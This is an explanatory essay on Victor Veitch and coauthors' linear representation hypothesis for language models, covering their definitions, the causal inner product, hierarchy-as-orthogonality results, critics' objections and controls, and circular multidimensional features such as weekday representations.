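# The linear representation hypothesis of Victor Veitch and coauthors: objections and replies

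## What Veitch and coauthors claim

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a neural network encodes a concept, such as whether a text is in French or English, as a direction in the space of vectors it computes with. In the standard example, from 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman" in the word vectors of an early language model, which suggests that one direction represents the change of sex. Researchers who study the insides of language models now rely heavily on the idea, because if a concept is a direction, they can measure it with a dot product and change it by adding a vector. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2023, and 612 two years later.

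The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became widespread before people agreed on what it meant. Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" in a December 2023 talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, and said he had quickly given up on whether it was true and asked what it meant instead. That question led to two papers, both with Kiho Park, also at Chicago, as first author. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, proposes definitions for the hypothesis. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, extends those definitions to categories and hierarchies.

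The ICLR paper assumes that linear representations exist and works out what structure they must then have. A companion paper that Veitch co-wrote, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), addresses why they might exist. It proves that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, the training objective and gradient descent (the standard training procedure) together favour linear representations.

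### The softmax layer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The group's theorems concern only the last step of that process, a restriction that matters because most practical work uses earlier layers. At that step the model has turned the input text x into a vector λ(x), the context embedding, which is the output of the final layer at the last token. Every token y in the vocabulary also has a fixed vector γ(y), its unembedding vector. The dot product of the two is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities:

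P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

So there are two vector spaces, one for contexts and one for tokens, and only the dot product joins them. When we compare two tokens, the denominator cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Adding a vector v to the context embedding therefore changes these log-odds by exactly v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), whatever the context. Most of the proofs in the two papers reduce to this identity.

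### What it means to represent a concept

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a latent (unobserved) variable that is caused by the context and causes the output. For example, the context "He is the" makes the value "male" likely, which makes "king" more likely than "queen". Word pairs such as (man, woman) and (king, queen) differ only in the value of this concept.

Two concepts are causally separable if a speaker can vary each independently of the other. Sex and language are separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

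Park and colleagues found that earlier discussions of linearity mixed three ideas. Some researchers meant that the differences between paired words all point the same way. Others meant that a probe, a linear function of the context embedding, can measure the concept. Still others meant that adding a vector can change the concept, which is called steering. The ICML paper connects these ideas. If every pair's difference is a positive multiple of one vector, then by the log-odds formula above, that vector is also a probe for the concept. Steering requires a vector in the context space, which one could in principle get by comparing "He is the monarch of England," with "She is the monarch of England,".

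The ICLR paper builds on the steering idea. A vector v is a linear representation of a binary concept W if, for every context embedding ℓ and every α > 0,

P(W = 1 | ℓ + αv) > P(W = 1 | ℓ), and

P(Z | ℓ + αv) = P(Z | ℓ)

for every concept Z that is either causally separable with W or subordinate to it. Adding the vector makes the target concept more probable and leaves those other concepts alone. "Subordinate" means that all the words Z chooses between lie inside a single value of W. The choice between dog and cat is subordinate to the question of whether the output is a mammal. The choice between dog and eagle is not subordinate to the choice between bird and mammal, because it straddles the two.

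The ICLR paper adds the clause about subordinate concepts. Without it, a vector could count as representing "animal" even if adding it also made mammals more likely relative to birds. Such a vector would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal". The definition is very demanding because it requires exact equality for all contexts and all the relevant concepts, which a trained network can at best approximate.

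### The causal inner product

Whether two concept vectors are at right angles depends on the inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles, and training does not determine one. If every token vector γ(y) is replaced by Aγ(y), and every context vector λ(x) by the inverse transpose of A times λ(x), where A is any invertible matrix, then every dot product between a context and a token stays the same. The model behaves identically, but the angles between token vectors can change. A cosine similarity in the raw coordinates may therefore be meaningless.

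Park and colleagues propose using a causal inner product, defined as one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They prove that, under such an inner product, a concept's vector among the tokens and its vector among the contexts become the same if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. This is convenient because word pairs are much easier to collect than perfectly matched prompts.

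To find such an inner product they add an assumption. Draw a token at random from the vocabulary. Learning that it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If readings of separable concepts are uncorrelated in this way, the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors gives a causal inner product. (It is one of a family, and the group has no principle for picking among them, a freedom that critics have taken up.) In practice this amounts to whitening, a change of coordinates after which the token vectors have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix:

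g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

The context embeddings get the inverse transformation, so the probabilities stay the same. The ordinary dot product then serves as the causal inner product.

In a toy two-dimensional vocabulary, "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The four points form a parallelogram. The step from male to female is (2, 0), the step from English to French is (1, 1), and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The covariance matrix of the points has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Under the inner product defined by this inverse, the two steps are orthogonal and each has length 2, so whitening turns the parallelogram into a square.

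The directions for sex and language are at right angles in this example because each combination of sex and language occurs exactly once, so the two are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If a second English word for a man is added at the same point as "king", the angle becomes about 100 degrees. The right angle therefore depends on the assumption that the two are uncorrelated, which real vocabularies satisfy only roughly.

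The ICML paper tests these claims on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts such as verb tense, plural, capital city and language. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words line up with a common direction far better than the differences between random pairs do. The exception is the relation of a thing to its part ("bus", "seats"). Most pairs of concepts are also nearly orthogonal, with larger inner products among verb forms and among language pairs, as expected. In the steering test, adding the male-to-female vector to the context "Long live the" moves "queen" to the top of the list of predicted next words and eventually pushes "king" out of the top five. However, the systematic tests measured differences between logits, which are not probabilities, as Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) later pointed out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*.

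### From directions to vectors

The ICML definitions rely on word pairs such as "king" and "queen". They do not cover the concept "animal", because "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. Park and colleagues call such a concept a binary feature, since the output either is an animal or is not. The definitions also represent a concept as a direction, which has no length, so it makes no sense to add "animal" to something else or subtract it from "mammal".

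Theorem 4 of the ICLR paper establishes the length of a feature's vector. If the animal feature has a linear representation, then every animal word has the same projection on it and, with a suitable choice of origin, every other word has projection zero. The slides for the ICLR talk, by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), illustrate this with "flower", "car", "tiger" and "dog". If "dog" had a larger projection on the animal direction than "tiger", adding the animal vector to a context would raise the odds of "dog" against "tiger". But by definition, adding the vector cannot change those odds, because the choice between "dog" and "tiger" is subordinate to animal. The two projections must therefore be equal, and by the same argument so must those of "flower" and "car".

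The length of the animal vector is set to the projection that the animal words share. A word's dot product with the vector, divided by the vector's squared length, should then be 1 for an animal and 0 for anything else. Taken literally, this means a starfish is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. This is a strong prediction, and anyone with the model's weights can check it.

### Hierarchy as orthogonality

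With lengths in hand, subtraction makes sense, and Theorem 8 describes what it gives. Part (a) is the claim that a parent concept's vector is orthogonal to the difference between a child's vector and the parent's. For animal and mammal:

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

Suppose the animal vector has length 3 and the mammal vector has length 5. By Theorem 4, animal words have dot product 9 with the animal vector, and mammal words have dot product 25 with the mammal vector. Words outside a category have dot product 0 with its vector. The difference v(mammal) − v(animal) therefore has dot product 25 − 9 = 16 with "dog", 0 − 9 = −9 with "lizard", and 0 with "car". Adding this difference to a context favours mammals over other animals, so it represents the contrast between the two groups.

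Both sides of that contrast lie inside "animal", so adding the animal vector must not change it. Under the causal inner product, this means that the animal vector and the contrast's vector are orthogonal. This step depends on the causal inner product having merged the token space with the context space. Otherwise, a vector that steers and a vector that separates words would belong to different spaces, and the angle between them would not have this meaning. In coordinates, the animal vector could be (3, 0) and the mammal vector (3, 4), with difference (0, 4).

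The vectors for a parent concept and its child are not orthogonal. In the example, their cosine is 0.6, because the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector orthogonal to it. The bird vector also contains the animal vector, so the mammal and bird vectors should be similar too. The other parts of the theorem concern differences between vectors. The animal vector is orthogonal to the difference between bird and mammal, and the step from plant to animal is orthogonal to the step from mammal to bird. Down a chain of concepts, the step from organism to animal is orthogonal to the step from animal to mammal.

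Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, by the convex hull of the vectors for those values, which is the smallest convex shape containing them all. This shape is a polytope whose corners are among those vectors. This is a definition, so it also assigns a polytope to a set of unrelated values such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

The more substantive result concerns categories whose values a model can vary freely, meaning that for any chosen set of probabilities over the values, some context embedding produces it. The vectors for the k values of such a category must form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron, in k − 1 dimensions. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no movement along that line could make fish more likely without also changing the odds between mammal and bird.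 If they form a triangle, a movement perpendicular to the side that joins mammal and bird can do this. Four freely variable values need a tetrahedron for the same reason.

### The WordNet data

To test the theorems on more than a few hand-picked examples, the group took its hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "mammal" below "animal", for example. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. Each category lists the tokens that fall under it, so every token listed under "mammal" also appears under "animal". Where a category had several parents, they used only one, and where a parent had a single child, they merged the two. Their main model was Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They repeated the noun analysis on LLaMA-3.

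Park and colleagues estimate each category's vector from its word list, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. They don't simply average the whitened token vectors, because individual words scatter widely around the average. Their method tilts the average away from the directions in which the category's words differ, so that the words' projections onto the resulting vector are close together, as Theorem 4 requires. Since a category has far fewer words than the space has dimensions, they also need a stabilised estimate of the covariance.

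The estimates do reasonably well on words not used to fit them. When the group fitted each noun vector on 70% of a category's words, the projections of the remaining 30% averaged close to 1 and those of random words close to 0.

The steering results match the definition less closely. Adding the plant-to-animal vector shifts the log-odds between plant words and animal words by 5.13 on average, and those between mammal words and reptile words by only −0.06. The definition requires the second shift to be zero for every pair of words, but its standard deviation is 1.22, so a typical pair still moves by about a quarter of the intended effect in one direction or the other. The calculation also uses no prompt, since the shift depends only on the token vectors, so it tests the geometry of the vocabulary more than how the model handles text.

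To test part (a) of Theorem 8, the group took each parent and child in the noun hierarchy and computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the two vectors. The cosines are close to 0, as predicted, but most pairs of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions also have cosines close to 0.

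## Whether the orthogonality results show anything about meaning

If most pairs of vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, right angles between concept vectors may not be evidence of anything about the concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, made this objection to both of the group's papers, first in forum posts in 2024 and then in a blog post for ICLR in April 2025.

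Their argument starts from the fact that the cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so even a cosine of 0.05 between random vectors would be unusual.

Whitening adds to the effect. When a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever they were before, and Theorem 8 then holds for any hierarchy one cares to invent. The critics' example has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They call a, b and c "bleggs", call d, e and f "rubes", and call a on its own a "lant". If the token vectors have length 1, the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3, and

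v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

which is what Theorem 8 requires of "animal" and "mammal". (The 2024 post uses the sum a + b + c, which gives −2. Theorem 4 calls for the average, so the slip does not harm the argument.)

Gemma-2B has 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues claim only that the vectors are then approximately orthogonal, with errors of order 1/√d. This is right for a typical pair. If the vectors have similar lengths, whitening makes the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs about 1/√d. But whitening doesn't determine which pairs depart from that figure. "Dog" and "cat" can still have a cosine of 0.3 if enough other pairs are closer to zero.

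The critics make a similar argument about the polytopes. In 2,048 dimensions, the convex hull of a few vectors is flat, like a triangle in a room, so another vector almost never lands inside it. Simplices are just as easy to get, since any three points that are not on one line form a triangle.

### Emotions and nonsense words

Golechha and colleagues ran the group's code, with the same settings, on two new sets of words from ChatGPT. One set sorts emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other has five nonsense categories of about a hundred words each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

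Joy and sadness are opposites, so the critics expected the joy words to have negative values on the sadness axis. Instead, the words clustered around zero, much as in the group's plots of animals. The nonsense categories gave the same result and also formed simplices. The critics then replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones, and the animal categories still produced right angles and polytopes.

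A reader commenting under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains why the plots look so alike. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so the mammal words help determine the animal vector and are bound to score highly on both axes. The group's code also seems to subtract the animal component from the mammal vector before drawing the vertical axis, which makes the axes perpendicular whatever the data. The critics are therefore right that the animal plot proves little, but their own plots are of the same kind, so they could hardly have shown a difference between real and random concepts even if one existed.

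Park replied online in October 2024. The critics had labelled one plot as showing that the sadness vector is orthogonal to the difference between sadness and joy, but according to Park they had never estimated a joy vector. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.2246, and the cosine between sadness and the difference was 0.6818.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71. The first is about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors, so joy and sadness are not orthogonal by default. It is also positive, where the critics expected a negative value. That makes sense if both vectors share an "emotion" component, since a context like "She was overcome with" makes both kinds of word more likely than "car". Steering from sadness to joy would mean adding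 the difference between the two vectors, so a positive cosine does not rule out steering in both directions.

Park said that the group's contribution was to give concept vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow by definition. The prediction to check is that tokens bunch at the corners, and Park acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed. But bunching is easy to get for words used in the fit. For example, a hundred orthogonal token vectors of equal length all have the same projection on their average, so a fair test must use words left out of the fit.

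Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The second version of the paper added three controls for the parent-child result.

### The random parent

As a control, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's was then far from 0. They took this to suggest that the orthogonality is more than a byproduct of high-dimensional geometry.

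A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this control can't support that conclusion. Let a be the child's vector and b the vector of an unrelated "parent", and suppose that they are orthogonal and both have length 1. Then

cos(a − b, b) = (0 − 1)/√2 ≈ −0.71.

Even if every pair of concept vectors were exactly orthogonal, the control would be far from zero, because b appears on both sides. The paper uses a similar control for chains such as organism, animal and mammal, where three unrelated vectors would give −0.5. Lee and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, writing that the contrast "largely reduces to the trivial observation" that a random vector has a non-zero length.

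The calculation also counts against the simplest form of the critics' objection. If a real parent and child were like two random vectors, they would give −0.71 as well. To get zero, the child's dot product with the parent must equal the parent's squared length, and high dimensions alone do not make the two equal.

### Shuffled tokens

The word lists alone can produce the orthogonality. In the shuffled control, Park and colleagues reassign the unembedding vectors to tokens at random. This removes all meaning but keeps the lists, so every token under "mammal" is still under "animal". The vectors being compared remain nearly orthogonal, with cosines close to 0.

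An appendix to the paper explains why, using averages in place of the paper's actual estimator. Suppose that a parent has N tokens, that n of them also belong to the child, and that all the token vectors are orthogonal with length 1, as random vectors of equal length nearly are in high dimensions. Write p for the average of the parent's vectors and c for the average of the child's. Then:

- c · p = n × (1/n) × (1/N) = 1/N, because the two averages have n tokens in common.
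- p · p = N × (1/N)² = 1/N.

The two are equal, so (c − p) · p = 0. The paper's example is a child set {dog, sandwich, running} inside a parent set {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. This is a larger version of the blegg example, and with it the group has in effect proved its critics' point. Park and colleagues also concede that their formal definition of hierarchy requires only set inclusion. They say they are interested in natural semantic hierarchy, so they needed a test that distinguishes it from set inclusion alone.

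### Independent samples

For that test, they estimate each category's vector from a random 70% of its tokens, drawn separately for each category. Some tokens in the child's sample are missing from the parent's, which breaks set inclusion. The real vectors still give cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones give about −0.2. They describe −0.2 as "highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space" and conclude that the orthogonality does reflect semantic structure.

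A cosine of −0.2 is certainly large next to 0.022. But the same kind of calculation with averages, again not from the paper, produces it from sampling noise alone. Suppose that the child holds half of the parent's N tokens and that all the token vectors are orthogonal with length 1. The expected value of c · p is still 1/N. The parent's average now uses only 0.7N tokens, so p · p rises to 1/(0.7N), or about 1.43/N. Therefore

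(c − p) · p ≈ −0.43/N,

and dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of about −0.24, whatever N is. It would be about −0.10 if the child held a tenth of the parent's tokens, and −0.36 if it held nine tenths. The shuffled result is thus about what one would expect from meaningless vectors, because a smaller sample leaves more noise in the parent's vector.

The real vectors contain the same sort of noise, but a component shared by the tokens of a category is enough to keep their cosines near zero. Suppose a parent category has 100 tokens, and a common component makes up a tenth of each token's squared length, with the rest unrelated. If the child is a random half of those tokens, the cosine is about −0.08 instead of −0.24. It gets closer to zero as the category grows or the shared component gets stronger.

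The child in this example has no meaning of its own. If the calculation is a fair guide, one could replace "mammal" with a random half of the animal words and still come close to passing the test. Neither the group nor its critics report that control. The split-sample result is therefore good evidence that animal words have something in common, but much weaker evidence that the hierarchy below "animal" is encoded as orthogonality.

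Beyond a shared component, orthogonality could mean that each kind of animal projects equally strongly on the animal vector, so that mammal words are no more "animal" than insect words. But this is also partly arithmetic. If the children divide the parent's words among them, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's averages, so the values of (c − p) · p, weighted by the children's sizes, must average to zero for any vectors. The informative quantity is how widely the values for individual children scatter around zero. That scatter is not small under every geometry, since the cosines move away from zero when the group skips the whitening. However, none of the three controls distinguishes a narrow scatter from the presence of a shared component.

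These calculations use plain averages, not the paper's tilted ones. Park and colleagues describe the two as similar when they explain the shuffled result, so the calculations should get the rough size of the effects right, though not the exact values. The tilt might also bring the real cosines closer to zero, since it is chosen to make projections equal.

Golechha and colleagues do not respond to the split-sample control. They discuss the animal plots and the heatmap of similarities between categories, and in the abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* they still call the Veitch group's results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". In the slides for their ICLR talk, Park and colleagues repeat the orthogonality claim and include the shuffled heatmap but do not mention the critique.

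### Held-out words and sibling categories

The better evidence for meaning comes from results that do not depend on right angles. One is the test on held-out words, whose projections fell from about 1 to about 0 when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. Random data can't reproduce the projections near 1, because a random token would not be expected to resemble the others on its list. The critics' poster states that Golechha and colleagues got "similar results" from random data, which is wrong for this test.

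The heatmap supports the same conclusion. It shows the cosine between every pair of noun categories, next to a map of how close the categories are in WordNet. In the real vectors, siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have clearly positive cosines, as the theory predicts. After shuffling, parents and children remain similar because they still share tokens, but siblings become nearly orthogonal. The words that some neighbouring categories share ("dog" could be both a domestic animal and a carnivore) can't explain this difference, because shuffling preserves those overlaps.

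The strongest sign of meaning in these data is that related categories are not orthogonal. This refutes the claim that the whole geometry is an artefact of high dimensions. It gives less support to the group's particular theory, because almost any account of how models learn, including those that have nothing to do with steering, predicts that related words will have similar vectors.

### Where the hierarchy comes from

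Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's geometry can predict which concepts are kinds of others. The method describes a concept by attributes, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", and finds a direction and a threshold for each attribute. Concept A then counts as a kind of concept B to the extent that A has B's prominent attributes. The attribute labels came from GPT-4o, and the correct hierarchy came from WordNet.

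For animals in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the method scored 77.1 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed and false relations. A baseline that used averages scored 66.7, and random directions scored 47.3. The method beat the averages in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject area, all except plants in Mistral-7B (57.1 against 60.5). The gap over random directions shows that the vectors contain information about hierarchy, but the averages already capture much of it. Xiong also used hidden states rather than unembedding vectors and did not test Theorem 8.

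Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, suggest where such information comes from. They counted how often nouns appear together within a 16-word window in Wikipedia and corrected for how common each word is. Nouns that are close in WordNet appear together more often, and the effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy.

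They used this regularity to derive how the vectors of word2vec, an early method that learns from word co-occurrence, should be arranged. For an idealised tree in which every concept has two children, they proved that the main directions of variation separate the broad branches first and finer ones later. In their example of living things, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

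They compared this prediction with Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors on small trees of 15 concepts taken from WordNet. The match was much closer than after shuffling the vectors across the whole vocabulary, and also closer than after shuffling them only among the 15 positions of each tree. The second comparison partly fills the gap in the ICLR paper's controls, because it keeps the same related words and changes only their places in the hierarchy. The result held with and without whitening.

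Nava and Wyart then repeated the parent-child test on artificial vectors that they built from the fitted exponential curve alone, with no language model involved. In these vectors, the cosine between a concept and its parent is about 0.29, and between siblings about 0.08. Using independent 70% samples, they again found parent-child cosines close to zero, although not exactly zero even without noise. Globally shuffled vectors moved away from zero, as they had in the ICLR paper. (They also used a random-parent baseline, which has the same defect as the original.)

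This makes it hard to treat the near-zero cosines as support for the group's steering-based definition, since word statistics produce them without any such assumption. Golechha and colleagues' explanation isn't fully right either, because the artificial vectors pass the test only when related words are similar. Park and colleagues never claimed that models have a special mechanism for hierarchy, and co-occurrence could well be why something close to their predicted structure exists. But Nava and Wyart's theory strictly covers only word2vec-style vectors, and they found a much weaker match in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

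## Features that need more than one direction

Critics of the orthogonality results accept that a concept has a vector but dispute what the angles between vectors mean. A separate objection is that some concepts need more than one vector. In May 2024, Engels, Michaud and three colleagues at MIT posted "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". Its main example is a circle on which language models represent the days of the week. For ICLR 2025, they retitled it *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025). The new title makes clear that the paper refutes only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

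### What counts as irreducible

Anyone can pair two unrelated numbers and call them a two-dimensional feature. To exclude such pairs, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds as an example of parts that are never active together, if each breed has its own axis, because a dog has only one breed.

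A circle is irreducible. Under any rotation of the axes, a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, so the coordinates are not independent. Both coordinates are also non-zero at almost every point on the circle.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper uses two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, that is, how many bits one part reveals about the other:

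S(f) = min I(a; b).

The mixture index is the largest share of points that a single linear measurement can place close to zero:

Mε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ), where the maximum runs over all v and c, and ε is 0.1.

An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. For the days of the week in GPT-2, S is 0.95 bits and M is 0.475. Almost half of the points therefore fall in one narrow band, so the weekdays do not meet the strict definition, though they are less reducible than a typical feature in the study.

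### Circles in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's hidden states (the vectors it computes between layers) as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The autoencoder is penalised for using several dictionary vectors at once, so to reproduce a circle, it tends to learn many vectors that point to different places around it. Neighbouring vectors are similar, so clustering the dictionary by similarity should group the circle's vectors together.

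Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, three showed the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Engels and colleagues first picked these out by eye. When they ranked all the clusters by the two scores combined, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Under another way of combining the scores, the months fell to 105th. They say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples. Such features may be rare, they may have more than two dimensions, or the method may miss them.

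### Whether models compute with the circles

A shape in a plot may play no part in what a model does, so the MIT group tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and GPT-2 only 8 and 10, even though GPT-2 has the circles.

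They then intervened on the two larger models. They trained a probe to read a position on the circle from the hidden state at the word "Monday", moved that position to another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole hidden state. When they tried a grid of positions in Mistral, the predicted day depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

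The circle carries the information about which day the question names, but this doesn't show that the model adds two days by rotating the circle two sevenths of a turn. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14. The copied states also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which a twelve-month circle would have merged because both mean September.

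This weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, but it does not support the view that the features are one-dimensional. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the intermediate sum on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The angle on the circle with period 10, for example, gives the sum's last digit. Changing the angles on these circles changed the predicted month, but only when the intervention was strong.

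### What the circles refute

According to Engels and colleagues, the linear representation hypothesis has historically been the claim that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that a model's state is a sparse sum of them. They cite the Veitch group's ICML paper, among others, for this, and dispute the part about lines.

The ICML paper defines what it would mean for a given binary concept to have a linear representation, and it reports that the thing-to-part relation failed its test. Lee and colleagues borrow a distinction between a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, and a weak one, that some are. The circles count against the strong hypothesis, but the ICML paper does not claim it, and the group's definitions neither assume nor imply it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims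 that differ in which representations they count as the same.

In fairness to the MIT group, the ICML paper dealt only with binary concepts, and the paper on categories appeared a month after their own. The later paper represents a category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, as the subspace spanned by the differences between the values' vectors. Park and colleagues prove that, if exact vector representations exist, all the words for one value project to the same point in this subspace. Adding a vector from the subspace to a context's vector can therefore change the odds among mammal, bird and fish, but not the odds between dog and cat, which are both mammals.

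Engels and colleagues concede in a footnote that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The circles are non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Both groups therefore accept multidimensional subspaces, and the remaining question is how points are arranged inside them.

### Seven days in six dimensions

If a model can give the seven days any set of probabilities, their vectors at the final layer must form a simplex in six dimensions. This sounds incompatible with a circle, but a simplex can cast a circular shadow. Number the days m = 0 to 6 and give each one six coordinates:

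cos(2πkm/7) and sin(2πkm/7), for k = 1, 2 and 3.

The dot product of a day with itself is 3, and the dot product of any two different days is −1/2. The days are therefore equally far apart and form a regular simplex. But the two coordinates for k = 1 place them on a regular heptagon in calendar order, so a plot of that plane alone shows a circle. A circle would therefore be compatible with the theorem even at the final layer. The circles that Engels and colleagues found were in middle layers, where the theorem does not apply.

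The other four dimensions are useful in the final layer. Suppose a class meets on Mondays and Thursdays, and the model has to predict the day of the next class. If the seven vectors were the corners of a heptagon in a plane, any context that made Monday and Thursday equally likely would make some other day at least as likely. If the vectors form a simplex, a context can make Monday and Thursday equally likely and more likely than the other five days.

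A regular simplex does not capture the order of the days, since Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. In the k = 2 plane, the days form a heptagon with Monday between Thursday and Friday. For calendar order to stand out, the vectors must be stretched along the k = 1 plane, which the theorem allows but gives no reason to expect.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a reason for the circle in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They prove that if how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, the word vectors of a simple embedding model consist of sine and cosine pairs like those above. If co-occurrence also falls off exponentially with that time, as it roughly does in real text, the slowest pair, which forms the circle, has the largest amplitude. Representations of the months in large language models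 follow a similar pattern. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those that produce the circle of fifths in the vectors for musical chords.

The simplex also complicates the claim of irreducibility, because Engels and colleagues list a simplex with one axis per value as a reducible mixture. If the seven days form an ideal heptagon and are equally common, a linear measurement can place at most two of them near zero, which gives a mixture index of 0.29. In the simplex's full six dimensions, it can place six at zero, which gives an index of 0.86. These calculations are not in the paper. Engels and colleagues ran their test only on two-dimensional planes, so it could not distinguish a circular feature from a two-dimensional projection of a simplex.

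One way to separate the two is to test whether points between the days represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to the time of day, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most, whereas an equally large step off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

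Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. That is closer to Park's account of a category with seven values than to a continuous feature. But weekdays are already discrete, so we can infer little from this result about continuous quantities such as colour.

### Curved features and nonlinear ones

Linear methods can easily isolate a feature that fills a plane by projecting onto that plane. The clearest example of a feature they cannot isolate comes from small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest, with 48 or 64 units, stored the tokens for different positions at different magnitudes,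 like the layers of an onion. Any direction cuts through several layers, so no subspace isolates one position. Networks with 128 units or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position. The result from the smallest networks therefore refutes the strong hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence about language models with thousands of dimensions.

Recent evidence from language models mostly concerns curves inside linear subspaces. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) states a multidimensional version of the hypothesis, in which each feature has its own subspace and its values can form a curve or surface there. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along their curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. The paper also shows that two-dimensional plots of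 the weekdays and months hide structure in a third dimension.

Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because later layers rely heavily on linear operations. A linear operation can recover only a linear function of the year from a straight line, but if the line bends through more dimensions, it can also recover other functions, such as the square of the year.

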